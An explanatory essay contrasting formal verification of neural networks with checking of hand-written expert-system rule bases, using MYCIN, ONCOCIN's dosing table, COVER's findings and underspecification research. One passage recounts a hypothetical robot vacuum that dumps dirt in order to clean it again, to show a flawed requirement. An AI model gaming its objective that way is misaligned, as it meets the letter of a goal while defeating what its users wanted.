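# Why symbolic verification gives little assurance about neural networks learned from examples

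## Hand-written knowledge, learned networks and the meaning of verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, written so that a proof can refer to it. Chip makers check circuit designs this way, and the aircraft industry relies on it for critical software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes one verification tool, Astrée, which checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as arithmetic faults and invalid memory accesses. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that researchers have checked mathematically against a formal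 specification.

Each of these systems began as a text or design that somebody wrote. A neural network begins as a large array of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. Researchers can and do prove theorems about the resulting network, but the theorems usually cover far less than users want assurance about. Much of the reason is that the two kinds of system store knowledge in different forms.

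### A program written in named terms

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on the diagnosis and treatment of infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. The overview *MYCIN* prints rule 050 in code and in English. The rule has three conditions: the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the bloodstream), the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract. When all three hold, the program records suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is bacteroides. The program calculated doses similarly. For erythromycin against bacteremia, it compared the patient's age with fixed thresholds to set the milligrams per kilogram and an interval of six or twelve hours.

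A physician can disagree with any line of this. She may think 0.7 is too high or want a different age threshold, and a programmer can then change that one line. Writing the lines was slow work. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls this work "knowledge engineering", the mapping of an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. PUFF, a program of the same period for interpreting lung-function tests, held 55 rules. Engineers obtained them from one specialist through long sessions, and no medical textbook recorded them.

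A rule base is a set of if-then rules over the concepts of a domain. An ontology is an explicit, hand-written list of those concepts and the relations between them, for example that bacteroides is an organism, that an organism causes an infection, and that a culture has a site. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the tradition behind both as one in which a symbol has no meaningful internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. Because those relations are written down, another program can inspect them. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that searched the rules of a cancer-treatment advice system for common errors.

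The symbols still need some connection to actual patients, and in MYCIN people supplied it. A physician typed in answers to the program's questions about symptoms, history and laboratory tests. The rules never had to determine whether a given patient's infection had really entered through the gut. This made the rule base easy to read, but it left out the part of the job that is hardest to write down, which is working out which symbols apply to a patient.

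### A network fitted to examples

An image classifier has to do that part itself, because its input is a grid of pixel values that no physician has interpreted. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition sorted photographs into a thousand classes and, as Bengio and colleagues recount, almost halved the previous error rate. Its designers fitted it to more than a million labelled pictures rather than writing down what a dog looks like.

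The network itself is a stack of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers **x** and turns it into another list **y** by the formula

**y** = f(A**x** + **b**).

The entries of the matrix A are the weights, which set how strongly each input affects each output. The entries of **b** are constants called biases. The i-th unit outputs f(b_i + a_i1·x_1 + a_i2·x_2 + …). The function f is usually very simple, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

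Training fits a network's weights to examples. It starts from more or less arbitrary weights. A program then measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times.

So far as the network has concepts, it represents each one as a pattern of activity across many units, rather than as an entry in an ontology. Bengio and colleagues call this a distributed representation. In their example, if the patterns for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, they have very similar effects on everything downstream, so what the network learns about one day carries over to the other without anybody writing a rule. This is the great advantage of the approach, but it also makes the network harder to check, because no line is marked "Tuesday" and a single unit may take part in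 several patterns at once (superposition).

People often call such networks black boxes, which is misleading in one respect. Anyone who has the file can read every weight. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, makes the point with two tiny networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

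The last two terms together always equal x₂, and the first adds whatever x₁ has in excess of x₂, so the result is the larger of the two inputs. The second computes

0.07 + 0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂).

Bollig remarks that it is less clear here what the network computes. For the inputs 3 and 2 it gives 3.049, for 4 and 9 it gives 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it gives 92.79. One might guess that it roughly computes the maximum of its inputs. Every part of the network is open to inspection, and a pocket calculator is enough to run it, but there is no statement of what 0.33 is for. MYCIN's 0.7, by contrast, was defined as the strength of the evidence for bacteroides.

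### What a proof establishes

A formal verification involves three objects: a model of the system, a specification, and a proof that the one satisfies the other. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, add a model of the environment, because most systems behave correctly only under assumptions about their surroundings. For a device driver, to take an example from *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the environment might be a model of the operating system. For a single network the environment shrinks to the set of inputs under consideration, and the claim takes the general form that Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use throughout their survey:

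for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

X is the set of inputs the claim covers, Y is the set of acceptable outputs, and f is the network. A single counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) is outside Y, refutes the claim.

Bollig's second network is small enough to try this by hand. Suppose someone wants to use it to compute the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 10 and can tolerate an error of 0.1. X is the set of all pairs of such numbers. Let f be the network's output minus the larger input (which the first network computes exactly), and let Y be the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The pairs (3, 2) and (4, 9) pass, with errors of 0.049 and 0.026. The claim is still false, because the pair (10, 0) produces 10.853, an error of 0.853.

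If both inputs must lie between 1 and 10, the claim becomes true. On that range, the first two ReLU units always receive positive sums and pass them on unchanged. The third does so only when x₁ is greater than x₂, which leaves two cases. When x₁ is at most x₂, the error is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂; otherwise it is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂. In both cases, the error stays between −0.006 and 0.063. This proves the claim for infinitely many pairs of inputs without explaining what the individual weights contribute to finding a maximum.

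Testing, which is weaker than verification, means running the system on chosen cases and checking the answers. The success of two pairs did not logically guarantee that the third would pass, and it failed. Liu and colleagues note that a network's input space is effectively infinite, so no set of test points can cover all of it.

Validation means checking whether the specification was the right one. The 0.1 may be too loose for the intended use, or the inputs may sometimes be below 1. Russell and colleagues describe verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. A robot that keeps emptying its dust container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt meets this requirement. They argue that no proof could have caught the mistake, because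 nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a book chapter on their rule checker, Suwa and colleagues divide the checking of an expert system into establishing that the knowledge base is correct and that the program applies it correctly. An expert can do much of the first job by reading the rules one at a time, but a trained network contains nothing equivalent to read.

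A verifier, meaning a program that searches for proofs, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or refutes the property. (In a rule base, completeness means instead that no rules are missing.) Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that returned "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They analyse a simplified model of the system that allows more behaviours than can really occur, so they sometimes raise an alarm about a correct system.

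Urban and Miné recall that no tool can decide correctness for every program, so each tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness. Plain ReLU networks are simpler than programs in general because they have no loops, only a fixed sequence of layers. Bollig proves that an algorithm can in principle settle any question about them that is expressible in linear inequalities and ordinary logic. A machine can therefore answer the question "does f(x) always lie in Y?", as long as somebody can write down X and Y and the machine has enough time.

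However, the verifier's answer applies to a model of the network. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a bound that holds for the exact model can fail for the deployed network.

### What a useful proof needs

A proof that gives real assurance about a system needs a vocabulary for describing the system's inputs and outputs, a specification written in that vocabulary, a computation that finishes in reasonable time, and parts that one can reason about separately.

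The terms in the worked example were easy to define because "the larger of two numbers" has a formula. For some real networks, the terms are nearly as easy to define. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a benchmark built around a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Its five inputs are measurements such as the distance to the other aircraft, its angle and the relative speed, and its five outputs are pieces of advice to the pilot. The engineers could therefore require that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. That requirement translates directly into limits on five numbers. An image classifier's inputs are numbers too, but each is the brightness of one pixel, and nobody has been able to write limits on pixels that correspond to "there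 is a dog in the picture".

Without the vocabulary, there is no specification either. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they have no ready answer. Bollig adds that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, we would probably not need the network. Researchers have mostly turned to properties that need no such definition, above all local robustness. This requires the network to give the same answer for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input, but that answer can still be wrong.

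The third need is a feasible computation, which depends on the size of the network. Working through three ReLU units took a paragraph. *Vehicle* (2024), a paper on a language for specifying and verifying programs with neural parts, reports that the largest network anyone had by then verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. In such a prover, a person and a machine build the proof together. Networks in use often have millions or billions of weights. Specialized automatic verifiers can handle larger networks than interactive provers can, but the computation they need depends heavily on the network and the property.

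Large software proofs stay manageable because they can be divided into parts. Urban and Miné describe how engineers give each function in a program a contract, which states what must hold when the function starts and what will hold when it ends. Someone proving something about the rest of the program can then rely on the contract and ignore the function's code. A network also has parts, its layers and units, but no one has written contracts for them, and it is hard to see what a contract for the third unit of Bollig's second network would contain except more arithmetic. So engineers usually separate the network from the surrounding program but do not divide the network itself. Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof for a program containing a network into three steps. The first shows that the network has some property stated over its input and output numbers, the second that this property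 implies another about the real quantities those numbers encode, and the third that the surrounding program is correct whenever the second property holds. The second step is delicate because the program's requirements concern things like velocities and switches, while the network's property can refer only to lists of numbers, which often have no direct interpretation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difficulty the embedding gap.

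## How rule bases and ontologies are checked

The embedding gap hardly arises inside an expert system, because its rules already use the terms that physicians or engineers would use to state their requirements. A program can look for mistakes by comparing the rules with one another. Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment protocols. A protocol specifies which drugs a patient receives at each visit and when the doses should change. Such a checker is useful because even hundreds of test runs on sample patients rarely guarantee a rule base free of errors, and a half-built system may not run at all.

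### One dose, eight cases

Each ONCOCIN rule sets one quantity in a stated context if certain conditions hold. The rules have no strengths of evidence like MYCIN's 0.7, because ONCOCIN treats every value as certain. The checker first sorts the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, then examines each group separately. In the published example, a group of seven rules sets the current dose of the drug Cytoxan for patients who receive it as part of CVP, a combination of drugs. A system builder has just added one rule and deleted another, and runs the checker to see whether these changes introduced errors.

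The program next collects the three quantities that appear in the conditions of the seven rules: whether the patient's blood counts are normal (meaning that they give no reason to lower the dose), the number of the current chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since the patient had significant radiation treatment. The first is yes or no. The other two are whole numbers, but the only number that appears in the rules is 1, so the program needs to distinguish only "1" from "other". With two possible values for each quantity, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The program lists all eight with the rules that apply to each.

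| Case | Blood counts normal | Cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that apply, and the dose they set | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 80: 250 mg/m² | |
| C2 | no | 1 | 1 | 667 and 67: 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | 1 | other | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C4 | no | 1 | other | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | other | 1 | 82: the smaller of 250 mg/m² and the previous dose | |
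| C6 | no | other | 1 | 600: the smaller of 250 mg/m² and the previous dose; 69: the same, but with a reduction for low counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | other | other | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C8 | no | other | other | none | missing rule |

Rule 76 requires only normal blood counts, so its condition also holds in C1 and C5, where other rules set a different dose. The checker does not count this as a conflict because Rule 76 is a default, and ONCOCIN tries defaults only after every ordinary rule has failed.

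In C6, two ordinary rules apply and set different doses. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would depend on which of the two the program tried first. Rule 600 also gives a patient with low blood counts the same dose that rule 82 gives a patient with normal counts, so rule 600 is more likely to be the wrong one.

Rules 667 and 67 set the same dose in C2, which does no harm until someone revises one rule but not the other. In a system that weights evidence, such as MYCIN, the duplication would be worse because the same evidence would count twice.

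No rule covers C4 or C8, the patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose and who are not in the first cycle after radiation. The default doesn't apply to them because it requires normal counts. The checker prints each missing rule in English, with its three conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the cancer specialist to supply. A single new rule that ignored the cycle number would cover both cases.

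In their later chapter, Suwa and colleagues report that regular use of the checker while building ONCOCIN found missing rules that the specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of them caused by a rule having the wrong context and therefore being in the wrong table. The specialists found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

### Four patterns that suggest an error

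ONCOCIN's checker compares rules only with others in the same table, so it misses faults that arise when one rule's conclusion feeds another rule's condition. Later programs followed whole chains of rules. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a review of the North American work, Preece sorts the faults these programs look for into four types of anomaly. An anomaly is a pattern in a rule base that suggests an error and can be found by a program that inspects the rules.

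A rule is redundant if removing it would never change the system's final conclusions, whatever the input. Suppose a rule base contains these three rules:

- A professor has a doctorate.
- Anyone with a doctorate is a graduate.
- A professor is a graduate.

The last rule is redundant, because the other two already lead to it.

A rule base is ambivalent, which is the general form of conflict, if some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot all be true. For example, one rule might classify every teaching assistant as staff, and another might classify every teaching assistant enrolled in a course as a student. If nobody can be both staff and student, the two rules contradict each other for any enrolled teaching assistant.

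Rules are circular when following them can lead back to the starting point. For example, one rule might be that anyone with a degree is a graduate, and another that any graduate has a degree. A program that tries to prove either fact from the other may never stop.

A rule base is deficient if it fails to produce a conclusion it should for some possible input. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, give an example with two rules, one assigning a low cost to small items and the other a high cost to large items. If items can also be medium-sized, neither rule assigns them a cost.

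None of these patterns proves that anything is wrong. Many programs tolerate circular rules because they detect loops, and engineers sometimes add a redundant rule on purpose as a shortcut. But a redundancy can also be a sign of another mistake. If one rule requires conditions A and B and another reaches the same conclusion from A alone, the first is redundant as written, though whoever wrote the second may have forgotten a condition. Only somebody who understands the subject can tell whether a condition is missing.

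### Meanings that somebody has to declare

Deciding whether two conclusions can both be true takes more than logic. EVA, the Expert System Validation Associate, which the Lockheed Corporation developed between 1986 and 1993, illustrates this. In its basic form, EVA could find that a set of rules led to both MALE(x) and not-MALE(x) for the same patient, because one statement is the other with "not" in front. But nothing in the form of MALE(x) and PREGNANT(x) shows that they conflict. In logic, they are just two different names, like TALL(x) and LEFT-HANDED(x), which are both true of many people.

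A user had to declare that MALE and PREGNANT are incompatible before EVA could detect a conflict between them. EVA's theorem prover then tried to derive both for the same x and, if it succeeded, printed the combination of inputs that would produce the conflict. Users also had to declare synonyms. Suppose one rule leads from p to q, another from q to r, and a third from s to r. The third rule is redundant only if someone has declared that p and s mean the same thing.

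The search for missing rules has this problem too. A table of all combinations will include pregnant men and, in an example from Suwa and colleagues, alcoholic infants, and a mechanical check will report that rules for them are missing. These reports were occasionally useful. The ONCOCIN checker once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the resulting discussion showed that the team had used several yes-or-no questions where a single quantity with several possible values made more sense.

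Experts can supply some of these declarations as checking proceeds. Preece and colleagues expect each round to reveal more combinations that somebody needs to rule out. But the declarations are also hand-written knowledge and can be wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, imagine a checker for descriptions of living rooms, with the background knowledge that a living room contains a couch and no bathtub. Someone then has to verify that knowledge too, and keep it up to date. O'Keefe and O'Leary give this as one reason most tools look for patterns that do not depend on the subject matter.

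The same kind of reasoning works on ontologies. An ontology's statements are called axioms, and a reasoner is a program that derives what follows from them. Suppose a university's ontology contains three axioms about teaching assistants:

1. Every teaching assistant is a member of staff.
2. Every teaching assistant is a student.
3. No member of staff is a student.

To check whether the class of teaching assistants can have any members, the reasoner assumes that it has one, Ana. She is a member of staff by axiom 1 and a student by axiom 2. But by axiom 3 she is not a student, because she is a member of staff. This is a contradiction, so the class must be empty. A rule whose conditions exclude each other has the same defect, because no case can trigger it.

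The three axioms are consistent, since a university with no teaching assistants satisfies them all. The mistake could therefore go unnoticed until somebody entered a real teaching assistant into the system. The reasoner finds it earlier, but only because somebody wrote axiom 3. Without that axiom, the first two would just imply that teaching assistants are both staff and students.

The contradiction also doesn't show which axiom is wrong, because removing any one of the three resolves it. At most universities the third is false, but an ontology without the second would pass the same check, even though it would no longer classify teaching assistants as students.

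### What the checks cost

Every additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in a table like the one for Cytoxan, so twenty conditions would need more than a million rows. ONCOCIN avoided this because its developers had assigned each rule to a context, which kept the groups small. Grouping does not always help. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules set the same quantity, so sorting the rules by the quantity they set would leave nearly all of them in one enormous table.

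KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, computed all the minimal combinations of input facts that lead to each conclusion. Suppose either a or b is enough for p, c is enough for q, and p and q together give r. The combinations for r are then "a and c" and "b and c". KB-Reducer worked through the rules in order of dependence, starting with those whose conditions mention only input facts, so the combinations for p and q were ready when it reached r. To detect ambivalence, it compared the combinations for incompatible conclusions and looked for a possible input that would produce both.

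Preece reports that KB-Reducer took 10 hours of processor time to check a base of 570 rules and generated 35,000 combinations of facts. That was acceptable because the check could run unattended. In the worst case, however, the number of combinations grows as 3ⁿ for n input facts, because a combination can include a fact, include its negation or leave it out. With 25 facts, there could be about 847 billion combinations.

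Ginsberg argued that this worst case would rarely occur. The number of combinations gets that large only if the rules distinguish between them all, and somebody has to write those rules. Even for 25 facts, the rule base would have to be larger than any that people had built by hand. Boeing's experience supported his argument. Its engineers extended KB-Reducer and applied it to seven of the company's own systems, and they found a variety of faults but never met the worst case. The tool still needed a great deal of computation, and they thought it would be more practical if it could check a rule base in increments.

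So the worst case stayed theoretical largely because people can write only so many distinctions. Training puts no such limit on a neural network.

### What COVER found in finished systems

The best evidence of how such programs performed on real rule bases comes from COVER, a checker from Concordia University in Montréal and Bell Canada. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal applied it to five systems that other groups had built, three in everyday use and two for demonstration. The developers had tested all five, were satisfied with the results and had delivered the systems to their users.

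COVER still found anomalies, and Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives counts for four of the systems. In DISPLAN, a health-care planning system of the British health service with 405 rules or similar items, COVER found 5 redundancies, 40 conflicts, 4 circularities and 17 deficiencies. TAPES, which recommended products for a maker of adhesive tape, had 5 redundancies, 4 conflicts and 16 deficiencies in 230 items. DMS1, which Bell Canada used to diagnose equipment faults, had 7 redundancies and 10 conflicts in 1,060 items. The fourth system, which diagnosed faults in NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a thruster backpack for astronauts, had 10 redundancies in 170 items.

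Some of these were plain mistakes. One NASA rule was meant to report a failure when the backpack's automatic attitude hold did not correct a roll. Its conditions included both "attitude hold off" and "gyro on", a combination that somebody had declared impossible, so the rule could never apply. The first condition should have been "attitude hold on". A user would not have noticed the error, because its only effect was that the warning never appeared.

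A conflict in DISPLAN was harder to spot. Under one rule, a homeless patient was not going home. Another rule marked every category of the home assessment as irrelevant for homeless patients. Each rule was sensible on its own, but "going home" was one of the categories, so the system could set it to both "no" and "irrelevant" for a homeless patient. Neither rule listed the categories, so a person who proofread the rules one at a time would probably approve both.

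COVER also raised false alarms. It flagged DMS1 for having no rule for the case in which a fuse has not blown, the user has replaced it and the voltages are still wrong. The designers did not need one, because nobody replaces a fuse that has not blown. Preece and Shinghal found that three kinds of anomaly were poor indicators of actual errors: rules that a more general rule made redundant, loops that the designers had intended, and missing rules for situations in which the system was supposed to do nothing. The most useful checks also took the least computation, such as looking for a condition that no input and no other rule can satisfy.

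To measure how many errors a checker misses, experimenters have to plant the errors themselves, because nobody has a full list of the errors in a finished system. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet used a 207-rule system that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. Colleagues with experience of debugging such systems made three faulty versions, each with about 25 plausible errors, such as a wrong number, a wrong attribute or a deleted rule. The researchers used the original version, in place of an expert, to define what was correct.

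Preece summarises the results in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. A consistency checker found at least 35 percent of the errors in each version. A completeness checker found at least 27 percent, as did test cases generated by a third program. Together, the three methods found at least 61 percent, and fewer than 29 percent of the detected errors were found by more than one of them. The methods therefore complement each other well, but they may have missed nearly two in five errors in the worst version.

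In another of the experiments Preece reviews, groups of developers and experts looked for planted errors in two systems for the nuclear power industry. Those using a checking program found almost twice as many errors as those reading the rules by hand, in 18 percent less time. With an improved version of COVER, they found 59 percent of the errors. A very simple checker did worse in a third experiment, on a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. It found 19 to 38 percent of the errors, depending on when in development the experimenters had introduced them. Testing against the system's intended functions found 62 to 92 percent, but the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in industry. These studies were all small, so their percentages should not be taken as typical of rule bases.

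### Why inspection works on rules

The checks work because people write rule bases with named conditions that take few values, so eight rows cover every patient on the CVP treatment. Each rule can also be understood on its own, so an engineer can see that "attitude hold off" should be "attitude hold on" without tracing the rest of the program, and can change that word.

The anomalies have no useful counterpart in a neural network. Two rules conflict if they set different doses for the same patient, but two units can push an output in opposite directions without being in conflict. Bollig's first network, which computes the maximum exactly, subtracts the third unit's output from the other two, and without that subtraction the answer would be wrong for negative values of x₂. Missing rules have no useful counterpart either. ONCOCIN had no dose for case C8, which revealed the gap in its rules,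 but a network of the kind described earlier computes an output for any list of numbers of the right length, even if nothing like it occurred among the training examples.

Rules have the further advantage that a checker can find these faults without a specification. Preece notes that redundancies and inconsistencies are suspicious in any rule base built on logic. Nobody had to specify the correct dose of Cytoxan for case C6 to see that two different doses could not both be correct. A cancer specialist then had to choose between them. The checkers always relied on an expert who could look at an isolated rule, recognise the intention behind it and repair it.

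### Coherence is not truth

Suppose a typist had entered 2,500 mg/m² instead of 250 in rule 80. The Cytoxan table would still have the same conflict, redundancy and two missing rules. Case C1 would have exactly one ordinary rule, so the checker would report no problem there, although the dose would be ten times too high. A specialist who looked at the table might well notice the error, but the checks only test how the rules fit together, so they can miss a false rule.

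O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge. Even if the software is completely verified, the model may be wrong, because the expert may have been mistaken or medical knowledge may have changed since the expert was interviewed.

Gaps in the expert's knowledge can go undetected in the same way. To keep its search for missing rules manageable, COVER checks only combinations of facts that the existing rules connect. If a drug is dangerous for patients with a certain kidney condition, and no rule connects the drug with kidneys, COVER may never report the missing rule. Preece regards this as a fundamental limitation of all anomaly checkers, because they inspect the form of the rules and have no knowledge about the real world.

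Going further requires a specification. Several groups tried this with rule-based programs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using theorem provers to show that a program could never reach a forbidden state. They succeeded mostly on toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or packing supermarket bags, and even these took a great deal of effort. Preece reports that obtaining a formal specification was itself a serious difficulty. John Rushby of the research institute SRI had suggested that where nobody could define the best answer, developers could at least specify minimum requirements, such as what a system must never do. Even this requires somebody to state the forbidden outcome in terms the program uses.

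## Why examples do not supply a specification

The dosing table for Cytoxan had eight rows. Two were empty and another gave two different doses, and a program could detect from this alone that something was wrong. In principle, one could write an image classifier as a table too, with a row for every possible picture and the network's label beside it. A common picture size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each value. Each picture then has 150,528 values, so the table would need 256^150,528 rows, or roughly 10^362,507.

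### A table with no gaps

Suppose someone had this enormous table and a computer fast enough to check it. The computer would find exactly one label in every row, because the network computes a score for each class and the program returns the class with the highest score, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Even the pictures of coloured noise, which would make up nearly all the rows, would have labels.

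If the labels "dog" and "cat" were swapped throughout the table, it would be wrong about nearly every dog and cat but would still have no blanks or conflicts. A program that answers "dog" to everything would also produce a table with no blanks or conflicts.

The check fails because it has no right answers to compare the table with, which is also why it would miss a tenfold overdose in rule 80. Preece notes that even EVA could find only symptoms of missing knowledge, such as a missing value. Missing values were informative because people who write rules one at a time forget cases. A classifier always produces a label, so this symptom never appears.

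Some changes to the classifier would bring the anomalies back. Its designers could add the answer "don't know", but whether that answer is right for a particular picture depends on what the picture shows. They could also have the network output several attributes at once and declare some combinations impossible, as EVA's users did with MALE and PREGNANT. If they declared "indoors" and "ski slope" incompatible, giving a picture both labels would be a conflict, though the declaration would be wrong because indoor ski slopes exist. Such a declaration is a small piece of specification, and it comes from somebody's knowledge of the world.

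### Defining a stop sign

For many tasks, nobody can supply the whole specification. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider a network that controls a car using pictures from its front camera. The car should slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Someone writing this requirement in terms of pixels would have to describe the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. Xie and colleagues point out, as Bollig does for dogs and cats, that anyone who could do this would not need machine learning, because they could program a detector directly from that description.

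A proof that the car slows down for every stop sign requires a formula S(x) that is true of exactly those pictures x that show one. A picture is a finite list of numbers, and the formulas that most verifiers accept consist of simple arithmetic and comparisons on such numbers. A computer could therefore evaluate S(x) for any picture, so S would be a perfect stop-sign detector. But engineers train a network because they have no such detector, so they do not have S either.

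Berry reaches the same conclusion in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*. He notes that "return only images that contain stop signs" describes the task simply, but that nobody has a usable specification that picks out all of these images and no others.

The argument does not apply to every use of a network, because an exact definition does not always yield a usable program. A winning move in chess is one after which the player can force checkmate. That definition is precise, but no computer can search through enough games to apply it to every position. A team could therefore sensibly train a network to choose chess moves even though the team can define a winning one. For stop signs, there is no exact definition to apply, so a faster computer would not help.

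The argument also rules out only complete definitions, so partial ones are still possible. A programmer can write software that draws a red octagonal sign into a street scene at a chosen size, angle and brightness. The pictures this software can produce form an exactly defined set, and one can require the network to slow the car for all of them. The set cannot serve as a detector because it contains no signs covered in snow or half hidden by a branch, but a network that fails the requirement still has a fault.

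Other partial requirements compare two inputs without describing what either of them is. Xie and colleagues give fairness as an example. Suppose x is a list of facts about a loan applicant and the i-th fact is the applicant's sex. The requirement is:

if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j other than i, then f(x) = f(x′).

The requirement is that two applicants who differ only in sex receive the same decision. It can be written without defining a creditworthy applicant, but it is weak. A network that rejects everyone satisfies it, and so might one that ignores the entry for sex but penalises occupations that mostly women hold. The requirement also needs an input for sex, and a photograph of a face has no such input. For concepts that no single input represents, Xie and colleagues propose using a second network in place of the missing definition.

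### What the examples leave open

Labelled examples give the right answer only at a finite number of points, and networks that agree at all of those points can differ anywhere else. The engineers' labelled pictures are therefore only a partial definition, though Seshia and colleagues describe "data as specification" as a common view in machine learning.

Bollig's first network, which computes the larger of two numbers exactly, can illustrate this. Add three more ReLU units to it, so that its output increases by

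1000 · (max(0, x₁ − 6) − 2·max(0, x₁ − 6.5) + max(0, x₁ − 7)).

The three terms are all zero when x₁ is at most 6, and they cancel when x₁ is at least 7. Between 6 and 7, their sum rises to 500 at x₁ = 6.5 and falls back to zero. The enlarged network still gives the correct output for (3, 2), (4, 9), (10, 0) and every other pair whose first number is not between 6 and 7, but it returns 506.5 for (6.5, 2). An example with x₁ = 6.5 would expose this error, but one could always construct a network with a narrower spike between the examples.

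Training would be very unlikely to produce such a spike. Trained networks usually do well on new pictures that resemble the ones they were trained on. The practical question is whether networks that come out of ordinary training and pass the ordinary tests still differ in ways that matter.

In the first version of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020, later version 2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, but the engineers have set them aside for testing.

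In a simple model of an epidemic, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for an average of D days. The number of infected people then grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore reveal β − 1/D but give almost no information about β and D separately.

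The later course of the epidemic depends on both. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is about

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD).

β = 0.3 with D = 10, β = 0.4 with D = 5, and β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 all give an early growth rate of 0.2 per day. All three pairs would fit the early case counts almost equally well, but the predicted peaks are 30, 15 and 6 percent of the population. A program that fits the model to the early counts could return any of these pairs, depending on its starting values.

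D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same data with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines, for example, the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy was almost identical on the standard test but varied considerably more on some altered pictures, such as pixelated ones. Networks for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern when tested on a type of camera that was not in the training data. Versions of the language model BERT that did about equally well on the usual tests differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

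These are old models, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current ones, but the underlying difficulty remains. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues gave robustness to small input changes as an example of a property that networks cannot learn from data alone, because it concerns inputs outside the data. Engineers try to add this robustness through adversarial training, in which a program searches for the small changes to the training pictures that most mislead the network, and the network then trains on the altered pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues consider this a partial solution and the problem unresolved. Even where adversarial training works, a person had to decide that small changes should not matter.

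### What Rushby asked of expert systems

Expert systems had a version of this problem much earlier. In 1988, Rushby observed that AI software generally had no precise requirements, so users did not know what correct behaviour would be and could miss failures.

One of his examples was R1, a rule-based program that worked out how to configure the components of VAX computers. A panel of 12 experts was supposed to examine its work on 50 orders at a time until it was good enough, but they looked at only the ten most recent orders in each of five rounds. The panel then judged R1 ready for routine use. A year later, a human expert was reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40 to 50 percent of them. Many of the test orders had been trivial, and the panel's members had disagreed about the right way to configure a machine. R1's rules were written down for anyone to read, but fifty examples were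 a poor substitute for a statement of what a correct configuration was.

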